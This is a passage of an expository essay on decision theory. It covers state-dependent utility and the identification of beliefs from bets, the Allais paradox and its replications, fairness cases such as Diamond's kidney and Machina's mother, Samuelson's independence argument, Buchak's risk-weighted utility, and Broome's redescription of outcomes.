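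Neither man seems irrational. As Baccelli explains, the fourth axiom requires an agent's attitude to risk to be the same in every state, and this is a condition for measuring beliefs by Savage's method rather than a requirement of reason. The axioms do at least detect both men. They don't detect a third, who thinks his wife has an even chance and would get twice as much from any sum of money if she were there to share it. Here are four bets, valued first by his own lights and then on the assumption that money is worth the same to him either way:

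| Bet | Even odds, money worth double if she lives | Odds of 1/3 that she dies and 2/3 that she lives, money worth the same |
|---|---|---|
| $30 if she dies | 15 | 10 |
| $15 if she lives | 15 | 10 |
| $12 in either case | 18 | 12 |
| $18 if she lives | 18 | 12 |

A bet that pays Mr. Smith x dollars if his wife dies and y if she lives is worth (x + 2y)/2 on the first reading, where he thinks her chances are even and a dollar is worth twice as much to him if she lives. It is worth (x + 2y)/3 on the second, where he puts her chance of survival at two in three and a dollar is worth the same to him either way. The first figure is always one and a half times the second, so both readings rank all such bets the same way. Savage's theorem gives the second reading because it assumes that a dollar has the same utility in both states. A decision theorist relying on the theorem would tell Mrs. Smith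 that her husband puts her chance of survival at two in three, when he actually thinks her chances are even.

Savage accepted that the problem was serious, but he replied to Aumann that he would live with it "until something better comes along" (quoted in Tsakas 2022, *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*).

### What the bets do determine

To see how much bets alone can teach us, we can drop the state-independence axiom from Anscombe and Aumann's theorem and keep the other axioms. Acts still form a mixture set, so some function V represents the preferences and assigns an even mixture of two acts the average of their values. This function is unique up to a positive affine transformation.

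Take any two acts f and h. Write (f, h) for the act that gives f's prize in the rain and h's prize in fine weather, and (h, f) for the reverse. An even mixture of f and h is the same act as an even mixture of (f, h) and (h, f), because in each state both mixtures give f's prize or h's prize with equal chances. Therefore

V(f) + V(h) = V(f, h) + V(h, f).

Now hold h fixed. The first term on the right depends only on what f gives in the rain, and the second only on what f gives in fine weather. So V(f) is a sum of one term for each state, apart from a constant that we can absorb into either term. The same argument works for any finite number of states:

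V(f) = v₁(f(1)) + v₂(f(2)) + … + vₙ(f(n)).

Here v_s(x) is what outcome x contributes to an act's value when x occurs in state s. The formula contains no probabilities.

Suppose another family of functions, w₁ to wₙ, represents the same preferences in the same way. Its total must equal a·V + b for some positive a. If we change the outcome in only one state s, the change in w_s must be a times the change in v_s. So w_s = a·v_s + b_s, where a is the same for every state but each state can have its own constant b_s. Conversely, any functions of this form represent the same preferences, because they multiply the value of every act by a and add the same constant.

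For the original walker, who gives each outcome the same utility in both states, the contributions are her probabilities times her utilities. To turn contributions into an expected utility, we can choose any probabilities that are nowhere zero and divide by them. The table does this with two different probabilities of rain:

| Outcome | Contribution in rain | Contribution in fine weather | Utilities if rain has probability 0.6 (rain, fine) | Utilities if rain has probability 0.75 (rain, fine) |
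|---|---|---|---|---|
| wet | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| dry but encumbered | 3 | 2 | 5, 5 | 4, 8 |
| dry and free | 6 | 4 | 10, 10 | 8, 16 |

Taking the umbrella contributes 3 in the rain and 2 in fine weather, for a total of 5. Leaving it contributes 0 and 4, for a total of 4. These totals are the same whichever pair of utilities we use. Baccelli (2019) shows in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* that, in general, we can replace a probability p_s with q_s if we multiply every utility in that state by p_s/q_s. He stresses that the new representation satisfies all of Savage's axioms, including the third and fourth, because the axioms restrict only preferences, and the preferences haven't changed.

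This freedom lets us give every agent who satisfies Savage's axioms the same probabilities, for example equal ones for all states, and attribute all the differences in their betting to utility (Baccelli 2021, *Expected Utility in 3D*).

We can't even tell from an agent's choices which states she thinks impossible. Baccelli's earlier paper describes a political expert who is convinced that a certain candidate will win an election, but who regards his victory as such a disaster that no payment would matter to her if it happened. She won't stake anything on it, so her bets look like those of someone who gives him no chance. Baccelli finds only weak limits on the agent's probabilities. A state that affects her choices must have a probability above 0, and one that doesn't (a null state) must have a probability below 1.

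Much more of the utility function stays the same, because the ratios of utility differences within each non-null state don't change. In the table, the utility difference between wet and encumbered equals the difference between encumbered and free, in both weathers and on both readings. Baccelli thinks this is all that most decision theorists want from a measure of utility, provided they aren't also trying to measure beliefs.

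Comparisons of utility between states depend on the reading. Getting rid of the umbrella adds 5 in either weather on the first reading, but on the second it adds 4 in the rain and 8 in fine weather. The bets determine how much a change in one state contributes to expected utility compared with a change in another. Each contribution is a probability multiplied by a difference in utility, and the bets don't determine those two factors separately.

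Because the constants are separate, we could add 100 to the rain contributions alone. Every act would gain 100, and the walker's choices would stay the same. So we can't tell from her choices among acts whether she likes rain.

### Which prizes are constant?

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 that there may be more than one state-independent reading. This is a problem for the reply that the state-independent reading is the natural one and the alternatives are mathematical curiosities. Their example uses two currencies, and the version here is adapted from Baccelli. Suppose a crown will be worth one dollar in state 1 and two dollars in state 2, and that value is proportional to the amount of money.

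An agent who is indifferent between winning $10 in state 1 and winning $10 in state 2 seems to think the states equally likely. If we pay her in crowns, each worth $1 in state 1 and $2 in state 2, she will be indifferent between winning 20 crowns in state 1 and 10 crowns in state 2, since either prize is worth $20 when she receives it. By the same reasoning, she seems to think state 2 twice as likely as state 1. Her bets satisfy Savage's axioms in either currency, but his theorem gives the states probabilities of 1/2 and 1/2 when the prizes are in dollars and 1/3 and 2/3 when they are in crowns.

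Each currency gives a unique set of probabilities, assuming that it has the same utility in both states. But an act that pays a constant number of dollars doesn't pay a constant number of crowns. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* traces the uniqueness of Savage's probabilities to this assumption that constant acts have constant utility. We can't tell from the agent's preferences which acts have constant utility. In a later paper that Baccelli quotes, the same three authors call state-independent utility "ineffable in Savage's language of preference over acts".

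Ramsey's method has the same difficulty. He begins with an "ethically neutral" event of probability one half. Some of his followers identify such an event by checking that the agent is indifferent to swapping the prize she gets if it happens with the prize she gets if it doesn't. The dollar bets pass this test, but they would also pass it if state 2 were twice as likely as state 1 and each dollar were worth half as much there. Ramsey's own definition requires that the agent not care whether the event happens. As Baccelli argues, this helps only if we also assume that the prizes' value doesn't depend on the event.

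Some theorists aren't troubled by this because they treat state-independence as a convenient convention for separating probability from utility. On this view, which Tsakas describes and then rejects, the resulting probabilities may not be the agent's actual beliefs, but they predict her choices among acts just as well. Tsakas replies that we often want to know someone's beliefs for other purposes. An investor who asks a property expert about future house prices wants the expert's beliefs, not a prediction of whether the expert will buy a house. The convention also can't help anyone compare utilities across states, because it assumes that each outcome has the same utility in every state.

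### Asking about imaginary lotteries

In 1983, Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed asking the agent to rank hypothetical lotteries as well as ordinary acts. The prizes in these lotteries are pairs of a state and an outcome, such as "she lives and I have $50". Each lottery specifies the chances of the states, so the agent's own beliefs about them don't affect how he ranks these lotteries.

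Suppose that the third Mr. Smith finds these two lotteries equally good:

- an even chance of "she lives and I have $50" or "she dies and I have nothing";
- an even chance of "she lives and I have nothing" or "she dies and I have $100".

Let U be his von Neumann–Morgenstern utility for the pairs. Since the probabilities are all one half, we can cancel them and rearrange to get

U(lives, $50) − U(lives, $0) = U(dies, $100) − U(dies, $0).

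So $50 would add as much to his life with her as $100 would add to his life without her. We already know from his real bets that he is indifferent between $15 if she lives and $30 if she dies. If p is his probability that she lives, then p × 15 × 2 = (1 − p) × 30, which gives p = 1/2. We use the imaginary lotteries to learn what money is worth to him in each state, and then recover his belief from the real bets.

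They also give us information about the separate constants. He can say whether he would rather have his wife alive and no money or be a widower with $100, and how large a chance of the first he would accept in place of the second.

The method works only if he values money within each state the same way when he imagines a lottery as when he makes a real bet. It also requires him to compare lotteries he could never actually choose between. Nobody can sell him a lottery that gives his wife a stipulated chance of survival, and to consider one he has to set aside what he knows about the operation. The walker had to do the same to consider the stipulated gamble meant to settle her probabilities in Jeffrey's theory. Economists who accept only choices as evidence will reject these comparisons. Baccelli argued in 2015 that every complete solution must use preferences that go beyond choices in some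 such way.

### Letting the agent influence the state

Drèze still relied only on choices, but instead dropped the assumption that the agent can't affect the probabilities of the states. Economists call this kind of influence moral hazard. For example, a manager whose bonus depends on profits may work to raise them. If different acts lead the agent to bring about different probabilities, her choices provide information that ordinary bets don't.

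Baccelli gives a simplified version of the argument, which we can illustrate with two states. Suppose that an agent's choices fit a utility function that is the same in both states, with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/2 under some acts and 1/4 and 3/4 under others. We try to reinterpret her as valuing money twice as much in state 1 as in state 2. Under the first group of acts, this works if we change the probabilities to 1/3 and 2/3, multiplying the first by 2/3 and the second by 4/3. Multiplying the other pair by the same factors gives 1/6 and 1, which add up to more than 1 and so can't be probabilities. The reinterpretation therefore fails, as does any other that changes the relative value of money in the two states.

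In general, Baccelli shows that there is no alternative if the agent can bring about as many linearly independent lists of probabilities as there are states. (Lists are linearly independent when none of them is a weighted sum of the others, with negative weights allowed.) Influencing the probabilities must either leave her utility unchanged or lower it by the same amount however she does it. We must also assume that the utility of an outcome in a state doesn't depend on the act that led to it. Otherwise, we could offset a change in probability with a change in utility separately for each act, and the original problem would return. The method doesn't apply when the agent can't influence the probabilities of the states, as with the weather.

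Baccelli's new result is that the algebra also works for some agents who have no influence at all. An agent might have several probability functions in mind and judge each act by whichever gives it the lowest expected utility. She in effect uses different probabilities for different acts, so her choices may rule out the reinterpretations in the same way. An expected utility maximizer uses the same probabilities for every act, so for her the problem remains unsolvable under the same assumptions. Even for the cautious agent, the set of probability functions we recover may reflect her dislike of uncertainty as well as her beliefs.

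### Betting on a proxy

Tsakas suggests betting on a proxy instead. In his example, a man is paralysed by a neurological disease, and his wife gives him a 10% chance of recovering within a year. Money would be worth more to her if he recovered, so her bets on his recovery would mislead us about how likely she thinks it is. But suppose he is in a trial of a new drug. She knows that he had an even chance of getting the drug or a placebo, but not which he got. The proxy is the treatment he got. Once we fix whether he recovers, she has no reason to care which treatment it was.

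We ask her to bet on which treatment he had, first on the condition that he recovers and then on the condition that he doesn't. Within each condition, money has the same value to her whichever treatment he had, so her betting odds show her beliefs. Suppose she thinks the drug would raise his chance of recovery to 30%. Her overall probability of recovery is then 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.2. Her bets will show a probability of 0.05/0.2 = 0.25 that he had the placebo if he recovers, and 0.45/0.8 = 0.5625 if he doesn't.

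An analyst who knows only these two figures and the even chance of a placebo can calculate her probability that he recovers. If r is her overall probability, then 0.25r + 0.5625(1 − r) = 0.5, so r = 0.2. Her probability that he recovers given the placebo is therefore 0.25 × 0.2/0.5 = 0.1. The placebo makes no difference to his health, so 0.1 was also her probability of his recovery before anyone mentioned a trial.

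If there is no trial, a doctor's prediction can be used instead, provided the wife knows there is an even chance that the doctor is a charlatan whose predictions are worthless. The method still relies on an assumption that we can't test with bets, which is that she has no stake in the proxy once his health is settled. If the drug had unpleasant side effects, she might care which treatment he had. Tsakas replies that we can choose the proxy after we know the states, so we can look for one that makes the assumption plausible, whereas Savage has to make his assumption about the states themselves. The calculation also requires the wife to accept the stated odds and update her beliefs by Bayes' rule, although Tsakas thinks we could correct for other ways of updating with more data.

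### What a common scale requires

We need a common unit of utility to compare a gain in one state with a gain in another, and also a common zero to compare levels across states.

If we know the agent's probabilities from a source that doesn't assume state-independence, we have the common unit, and we can divide each contribution by the probability of its state to get the utility. This is how we would use the proxy method to find that money is worth more to the wife if her husband recovers.

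Her probabilities and bets don't determine the common zero. If we added a million to every utility in the state where her husband stays paralysed, she would still make the same bets on his recovery and on the proxy. Tsakas also uses the utilities he identifies to rank the states, and on this ranking she prefers her husband to recover. She surely does, but the ranking needs either a convention about where each state's zero lies or some evidence besides her bets. The lotteries over pairs of states and outcomes supply such evidence because the agent compares one state directly with another. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) similarly recovers a unique utility for potential outcomes by having the agent rank prospects across states as well as within one.

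Where we set the zero of utility in each state doesn't affect an agent's choices among bets if she can't change the states' probabilities, but it matters if she can. If Mr. Smith could pay for a better surgical team and raise his wife's chance of survival from 0.5 to 0.6, the value to him would be a tenth of the difference in utility between her living and her dying, minus the utility of the money he spent. We can't infer that difference from his bets on the operation.

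## Can what did not happen change the value of what did?

Mr. Smith's bets satisfied separability because the value of his prize if his wife lived did not depend on the prize he would collect if she died. Two well-known patterns of preference violate separability. In both, people seem to judge what happened partly by what would have happened otherwise.

### A certain 3,000 or a chance of 4,000

One of the patterns is Allais's, which he first described with imaginary prizes of hundreds of millions of francs. The best-known version comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who put two questions to groups of 95 people in 1979. The certain-prize question offered 3,000 Israeli pounds for sure, about a month's income for a typical family, or an 80% chance of 4,000. The long-odds question offered the same prizes at a quarter of the chances. These are the shares choosing each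 option:

| Question | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| Certain prize | 3,000 for certain: 80% | 80% chance of 4,000: 20% |
| Long odds | 25% chance of 3,000: 35% | 20% chance of 4,000: 65% |

If the same 95 people answered both questions, at least 45% chose the majority option both times, since only 20% chose the other option on one question and 35% on the other question. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022) report in *How common is the common-ratio effect?* that the raw data are lost, so nobody can calculate the exact share.

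No expected utility maximizer can strictly prefer both majority options. Set the utility of winning nothing at 0 and the utility of 4,000 at 1, and let u be the utility of 3,000. Preferring the certain 3,000 requires

u > 0.8 × 1, so u > 0.8.

Preferring the 20% chance of 4,000 requires

0.2 × 1 > 0.25 × u, so u < 0.8.

No value of u satisfies both. A cautious person with a high u should take the safer option both times, and a bold person with a low u should take the riskier option both times.

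To see why expected utility theory ties the two questions together, suppose that one draw from a hundred tickets settles the long-odds gambles:

| | Tickets 1–20 | Tickets 21–25 | Tickets 26–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% chance of 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | nothing |
| 20% chance of 4,000 | 4,000 | nothing | nothing |

Tickets 26 to 100 lose either way. If we ignore them, the choice is between a certain 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000, as in the certain-prize question. Separability requires us to ignore tickets on which the options agree, and so to answer both questions the same way.

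Regret is a common explanation of why many people prefer a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. Someone who turns down the certain 3,000 and wins nothing knows that the gamble cost them 3,000. Someone who takes the 20% chance of 4,000 would lose with 80 of 100 tickets, but 75 of those would have lost with the safer option too, so if they lose, they will probably have nothing to reproach themselves with.

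### How common is the pattern?

*Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020) tested most of Kahneman and Tversky's questions on 4,098 people in 19 countries. The original results replicated for 94% of the questions, though some effects were weaker. This makes it unlikely that the 1979 findings were a fluke of small samples, but the 94% figure covers all the questions together, so it is only weak evidence about this particular pair.

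Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann reanalysed 14,909 observations from 143 experimental designs that used pairs of this kind, in which one question scales down the chances in the other. Allais's pattern appeared in 59.4% of the designs. In 30.1% there was no clear effect, and in 10.5% the violations mostly went the other way, with people gambling when one prize was certain and choosing the safer option when the odds were long. An earlier reanalysis covered another of Allais's examples, in which the options share a large chance of the same prize, and found corresponding figures of 46.9%, 33.3% and 19.8%.

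How often the pattern appears depends a good deal on the design of the experiment. Blavatskyy and colleagues find it more often when the prizes are large but hypothetical, when the smaller prize is close to the larger one, when the chances shrink a lot between the questions, and when the experimenter states plain probabilities instead of frequencies or a lottery in stages. Kahneman and Tversky used large hypothetical prizes and plain probabilities, which may partly explain why their majorities were so big. With large real prizes, the most common response was to play safe both times, as expected utility theory allows.

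Error may also explain some of the pattern, a possibility the economist Graham Loomes raised in 2005. The long-odds options differ in expected utility by only a quarter as much as the certain-prize options, so a person trying to maximize expected utility will more easily pick the wrong one by accident. But such accidents push the answers towards an even split. They could shrink an 80% majority for the safer option, but they couldn't turn it into a 65% majority for the riskier one.

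Kahneman and Tversky also asked 141 people about a two-stage game. There was a 75% chance that the game would end at once with nothing. Before it began, players had to choose what they would receive if they got through: a certain 3,000 or an 80% chance of 4,000. The overall chances are the same as in the long-odds question, yet 78% chose the 3,000. A defender of separability can say that people ignore the shared losing tickets once the description makes it obvious that they are shared. The regret explanation fits equally well, though, because a player who gets through and then loses knows they gave up a certain 3,000.

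### One kidney, two patients

The other pattern concerns fairness. The economist Peter Diamond raised the problem in 1967, and Bradley and Stefánsson illustrate it with a hospital that has one kidney for two equally deserving patients, here called Ann and Bob. The hospital can give the kidney to Ann, give it to Bob, or toss a fair coin to decide, and many people strictly prefer the toss to either other option.

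Suppose we try to represent this preference with a utility of a for "Ann gets the kidney" and b for "Bob gets the kidney". The coin toss then has an expected utility of 0.5a + 0.5b. For the toss to be better than giving the kidney to Ann, we need

0.5a + 0.5b > a, which simplifies to b > a.

For it to be better than giving the kidney to Bob, we need

0.5a + 0.5b > b, which simplifies to a > b.

We can't have both, because an average of two numbers is never greater than the larger one. This is also true of a weighted average, so a biased coin wouldn't help.

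This case involves no small probabilities that people might misjudge and no sums of money to weigh. Diamond was willing to accept the sure-thing principle for a person's choices about their own affairs, but he rejected it for a society's choices because he thought a society could reasonably care about how it reaches a result as well as about the result.

Bradley and Stefánsson show that dropping separability is not enough to solve the kidney problem, because Jeffrey's theory does without separability and has the same problem. In his theory, an act can change the probabilities of the states, so one act can be better than another by making a good state more likely, even if its prizes are no better in any state. But if the only outcomes are "Ann gets the kidney" and "Bob gets the kidney", the desirability of the toss is still a weighted average of theirs. We have therefore also assumed that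 Ann's getting the kidney is worth the same whether or not Bob had a chance of it.

### Why the mother does not toss again

Mark Machina published a domestic version of the problem in 1989, in which a mother has one treat and two children. In the version told in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the children are Abbie and Ben. The mother would rather give the treat to Ben than to Abbie, but she would rather toss a coin than do either. She has a favourite outcome, so she isn't using the coin to break a tie.

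In Machina's story, the boy has read some decision theory. Before the toss, he gets his mother to confirm in writing that she would rather toss a coin than give the treat to his sister. He loses the toss. As his mother is about to hand over the treat, he shows her the statement and asks her to toss again. She can now either give the treat to his sister or toss a coin, and she has said she prefers to toss. He can make the same argument if he loses again.

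The mother tells Ben that he had his chance, and gives his sister Abbie the treat. If she had given it to Abbie without a toss, Ben would never have had a chance of getting it. Now he has had an even chance, and another toss wouldn't make the result any fairer. Ben assumes that how the coin could have landed stops mattering once it has landed. His mother tossed the coin because she thinks it still matters, so her preference for a toss doesn't show that she should toss again.

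### Samuelson's argument

Separability often fails for ordinary goods. The value of a bottle of tonic may depend on whether there is gin to go with it, a relationship economists call complementarity. Early critics of expected utility theory objected that the independence axiom ruled out complementarity. According to HET Website's *The Early Debates*, von Neumann and Morgenstern hadn't stated this axiom. Jacob Marschak and Paul Samuelson each proposed it a few years later, and Edmond Malinvaud then showed that the original axioms already implied it.

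Samuelson at first thought that expected utility was only a convenient approximation. *Samuelson & Expected Utility* (2017) attributes his change of mind to a sentence in a letter that Savage wrote in 1950. Savage wrote that any sane person would prefer one action to another if its consequence is no worse whatever happens and is sometimes better.

Samuelson (1952), in *Probability, Utility, and the Independence Axiom*, explained why gambles are different from gin and tonic. Suppose that ticket A pays the prize A₁ if a coin lands heads and A₂ if it lands tails, and that ticket B pays B₁ or B₂. Either prize may itself be a gamble. Samuelson's axiom is that if A₁ is at least as good as B₁, and A₂ is at least as good as B₂, then ticket A is at least as good as ticket B. Spelled out, the argument for it runs as follows:

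1. The coin lands heads or tails, and never both.
2. So nobody ever receives a ticket's heads prize together with its tails prize.
3. A prize that nobody receives can't affect the value of one that somebody does receive.
4. So if the coin lands heads, ticket A turns out at least as well as ticket B, because A₁ is at least as good as B₁. The same is true of A₂ and B₂ if it lands tails.
5. So ticket A is at least as good as ticket B.

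Samuelson goes almost straight from the opening premise to the conclusion. He says the tails prizes shouldn't "contaminate" the choice between the heads prizes. Although people can drink gin and tonic together, they can't win both a heads prize and a tails prize on the same bet.

The axiom conflicts with both patterns. Suppose the hospital finds it equally good for Ann or Bob to get the kidney. It could toss a coin, giving the kidney to Ann on heads and Bob on tails, or give it to Ann regardless. These options have the same result on heads and equally good results on tails, so the axiom implies that they are equally good. For the Allais choices, suppose two tickets pay nothing unless a biased coin with a 25% chance of heads lands heads. On heads, one ticket gives a certain 3,000 and the other gives an 80% chance of 4,000. The axiom implies that anyone who prefers the certain 3,000 by itself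 should also prefer the ticket that offers it.

John Broome endorsed the reasoning in his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*. He asked how something that never happens could affect the value of something that does, and he thought the difficulty of answering created a presumption in favour of separability. He accepted that regret and fairness can matter, but he would include them in the description of what happens.

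### Caring about the other side of the coin

Bradley and Stefánsson distinguish two ideas in Samuelson's argument. The premise that a prize the agent doesn't receive can't affect the value of one she does is ethical actualism, while the conclusion is a form of separability. An agent can accept separability and reject actualism, as the walker did when she gave a small fixed value to the fact that she would have stayed dry if it had rained.

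Imagine two hospital directors who judge the result after the coin has landed heads. The partisan director favours Bob. She gives the result 6 points if Bob gets the kidney and 4 if Ann does. She also cares who would have got it on tails, and adds 2 points if Bob would have and only 1 if Ann would have. The fair-minded director gives 5 points whoever gets the kidney, and adds 2 if the other patient would have got it on tails.

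| Who gets it on heads | Who would have got it on tails | Partisan director | Fair-minded director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Ann | 5 | 5 |
| Ann | Bob | 6 | 7 |
| Bob | Ann | 7 | 7 |
| Bob | Bob | 8 | 5 |

Both directors reject actualism. Even when they know that the coin landed heads and Ann got the kidney, they think it better that Bob would have got it on tails. But the partisan director's values are separable, because giving the kidney to Bob instead of Ann on tails adds 1 point, whoever gets it on heads. For the fair-minded director, the same change adds 2 points if Ann gets the kidney on heads and subtracts 2 if Bob does.

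Suppose that each director would judge a tails result by the same rule. Averaged over heads and tails, the partisan director's values are 5 for giving Ann the kidney regardless, 6.5 for a toss between them, and 8 for giving it to Bob regardless. Someone who cares only about who gets the kidney, and assigns a utility of 5 to Ann getting it and 8 to Bob getting it, would have the same expected utilities. So we couldn't tell from the partisan director's choices before the toss that she cares about what doesn't happen. We would have to ask her to compare the arrangements supposing that the coin has landed heads. The fair-minded director's averages are 5, 7 and 5, which no utilities for "Ann gets it" and "Bob gets it" can produce.

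An agent can also accept actualism and violate separability if what would happen in one case is evidence about what would happen in another. Bradley and Stefánsson use the example of a prize hidden in one of two boxes. A contestant plans to open the left box and cares only about whether she wins. She would be glad to learn that she would find the prize if she opened the left box, but not if she had already learned that the right box was empty, because she would already know this. The value to her of one of these facts therefore depends on the other, although she doesn't care for its own sake about any prize she might have won.

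Samuelson therefore needs more than actualism to reach his conclusion. According to Bradley and Stefánsson, he must also assume, among other things, that what would happen in one state gives no information about what would happen in the other. They think these further assumptions hold in the kidney and Allais cases. If so, anyone who wants to defend the preferences in their terms has to reject actualism itself.

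### Are the preferences mistaken?

When Savage first saw a version of Allais's choices, he gave the Allais pattern of answers, as most people do. He then set the options out in a table of a hundred tickets, noticed that the options in each pair differed on only eleven of them, and changed one of his answers. He felt that he had corrected an error, and Jeffrey was satisfied with this view. But other people may look at the same table and keep their answers. The table shows that the options in each pair agree on the other 89 tickets, but the dispute is about whether those tickets should be allowed to affect the choice.

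A practical argument also supports Savage. According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, almost any violation of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms can lead an agent to follow a plan that is sure to leave her worse off than another plan she could have followed. Suppose a gambler with Allais's preferences holds a 25% chance of 3,000. She pays a small fee to exchange it for a game with a 25% chance of reaching a second stage, where she would have an 80% chance of 4,000. If she reaches it, we offer to replace the remaining gamble with a certain 3,000 for another small fee, and she accepts. Overall, she ends up with the same 25% chance of 3,000 that she started with, minus the fees.

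If the gambler sees this coming, she will refuse the first exchange, passing up a game she prefers to her own ticket because she can't trust herself to play it to the end. She could try to follow the mother's example and stick to her plan, on the grounds that she has already run a large risk of winning nothing. This might work if she cares about the riskiness of the whole plan. It won't work if her reason is regret, because if she lost at the second stage, she would have just turned down a certain 3,000.

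### Regret or risk?

Regret may not be the right explanation of the Allais pattern. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes someone who faces the Allais choices near the end of life. The draw will take place after their death, and the money will go to their children, who will never hear about the draw. Nobody will feel regret, but this person might still prefer the certain prize in the first choice and the riskier option in the second, where the odds are long. The example also matters for actualism, because an actualist can count regret against an outcome only if someone actually feels it.

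Lara Buchak explains the pattern by people's attitudes to risk. In her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, an agent has a function r as well as utilities and probabilities. It determines how much weight she gives to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. If a gamble yields a better prize with probability p and a worse one otherwise, its value is

u(worse) + r(p) × (u(better) − u(worse)).

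Expected utility theory is the special case in which r(p) = p. Suppose instead that r(p) is halfway between p and p², and that utility is proportional to money, so that 3,000 has utility 0.75 and 4,000 has utility 1. The certain 3,000 is worth 0.75, while the 80% chance of 4,000 is worth (0.8 + 0.64)/2 = 0.72. The 25% chance of 3,000 is worth 0.156 × 0.75 = 0.117, while the 20% chance of 4,000 is worth 0.12. This agent therefore prefers the certain 3,000 in the first choice and the chance of 4,000 in the second, as the majority did.

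Her utilities depend only on the money she wins, so she can agree with Samuelson that nothing else affects how well things turn out. She can also accept his axiom whenever the prizes are sums of money. She disagrees with him when a prize is itself a gamble, as it has to be in the Allais case. An 80% chance of 4,000 still leaves the outcome open, and she may judge it differently by itself than as part of a longer gamble.

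Buchak's theory can't explain the kidney case. Since r(p) is never more than 1, no gamble can be worth more than its best prize. Bradley and Stefánsson count this against the theory, because they think that both patterns come from a concern with what might have been and should have the same explanation. That is a good reason to prefer their account only if the Allais pattern does come from such a concern. The answers to Kahneman and Tversky's questions can't show whether it does, because a person who fears regret and a person who dislikes risk may give the same answers.

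The case for fairness doesn't depend on anyone's attitude to risk. Many people would want the hospital to toss a coin even if it had no favourites and the patient who lost would die without learning how it chose. The toss would then lack the ordinary effects, such as preventing favouritism or sparing the loser some resentment, that a follower of Samuelson could use to explain its value. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* says that it would be absurd to deny that a rational agent can value fairness, and that there is nothing incoherent in wanting predictability either. Bradley and Stefánsson agree that such preferences can be rational, but they don't try to explain why a chance that came to nothing should have moral value.

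## Can the counterfactual be written into the description of the outcome?

The most common defence of expected utility theory is that the kidney case only looks like a problem because we have described its outcomes too coarsely. If the only outcomes are "Ann gets the kidney" and "Bob gets the kidney", no utilities can make tossing a coin better than both giving the kidney straight to Ann and giving it straight to Bob. But if it matters that Bob had a fair chance, then "Bob loses after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Bob loses" and can have a different utility.

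### Four outcomes instead of two

Suppose the hospital director has the utilities in brackets:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Give it to Ann | Ann gets it outright (5) | Ann gets it outright (5) |
| Give it to Bob | Bob gets it outright (5) | Bob gets it outright (5) |
| Toss the coin | Ann gets it by a fair toss (7) | Bob gets it by a fair toss (7) |

The toss has an expected utility of 7, and the other options have 5. The fair-minded director's averages were the same, but we now include the other patient's chance, which is worth 2 points to her, in the description of what happened. The conflict with separability also disappears, because tossing the coin and giving the kidney to Ann no longer have the same result on heads.

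The mother with one treat needs different numbers because she favours Ben. She might assign a utility of 3 to Abbie getting the treat outright and 5 to Ben getting it outright, and add 2 in either case if a toss decided it. The toss is then worth (5 + 7)/2 = 6. But if Abbie wins, giving her the treat is worth 5, and another toss still seems to be worth 6. To explain why the mother doesn't toss again, we need two more outcomes, in which Abbie or Ben gets the treat after the mother has set aside the result of a fair toss. Their utilities must average less than 5.

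The same method can account for the Allais pattern. Let winning nothing have utility 0, winning 3,000 have 0.75 and winning 4,000 have 1, but let "nothing, after turning down a certain 3,000" have −0.5. An 80% chance of 4,000 then has an expected utility of 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, less than the 0.75 for a certain 3,000. When neither option is certain, winning nothing has utility 0, so a 20% chance of 4,000 has an expected utility of 0.2, more than the 0.1875 for a 25% chance of 3,000.

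In *Weighing Goods*, John Broome writes both regret and fairness into the description of the outcome. Paul Weirich proposed in 1986 that the risk an option involves is one of its consequences. His version also covers the person who makes the Allais choices at the end of life, when nobody will be left to feel regret. As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out, if this person gambles and loses, part of the outcome is that they took a risk they could have avoided. This is true whether or not anyone minds afterwards.

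*Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin 2021) includes two of Amartya Sen's examples that involve no gambling. A polite guest takes the middle slice from a plate of three. When the largest slice is missing, she takes the smallest, because the middle slice would now be the larger of the two. Another guest accepts an invitation to tea, but stays away when the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Each guest reverses a preference because of an option she doesn't take. Sen later distinguished "culmination outcomes", which include only what the chooser ends up with, from "comprehensive outcomes", which also include the process of choosing. Taking the middle slice is a different comprehensive outcome when a larger one is left for someone else. However, Sen wanted to show that formal consistency conditions can't capture everything about rational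 choice, not to protect the axioms.

### Does redescription make the axioms empty?

We needed six outcomes to describe what the mother might do with one treat, and nothing so far stops us from adding more. Howard Raiffa complained in 1968 that, if we accept this reply to Allais, "no longer is zero the same as zero".

Broome developed the worry with the example of Maurice, which Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reconstructs. Maurice would rather stay at home than go to Rome, rather go to Rome than go mountaineering, and rather go mountaineering than stay at home. These preferences form a cycle. But Maurice explains that staying at home would make him look like a coward if he had turned down mountaineering, and not if he had turned down Rome. He therefore has four outcomes in mind, and he ranks them without a cycle:

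home instead of Rome ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home instead of mountaineering.

But anyone with cyclic preferences can also write the counterfactual into the outcome. If every outcome's description includes the rejected option, no outcome appears in two different pairwise choices, so no pattern of such choices can violate transitivity.

Broome suggests two remedies. The first is a principle of individuation, which counts two outcomes as distinct exactly when some difference between them would justify a preference. If looking like a coward doesn't justify one, staying at home is a single outcome and Maurice's preferences are cyclic. The second is a set of rational requirements of indifference. We can divide outcomes as finely as we like, but an agent must be indifferent between two of them unless some difference makes a preference rational. By transitivity, Maurice's ranking commits him to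 preferring "home instead of Rome" to "home instead of mountaineering", so he is still irrational if rationality requires him to be indifferent between these. On either remedy, the hospital director may distinguish losing a fair toss from losing without one if it is rational to care about fair chances. She presumably couldn't justify preferring one toss to another because of the year on the coin.

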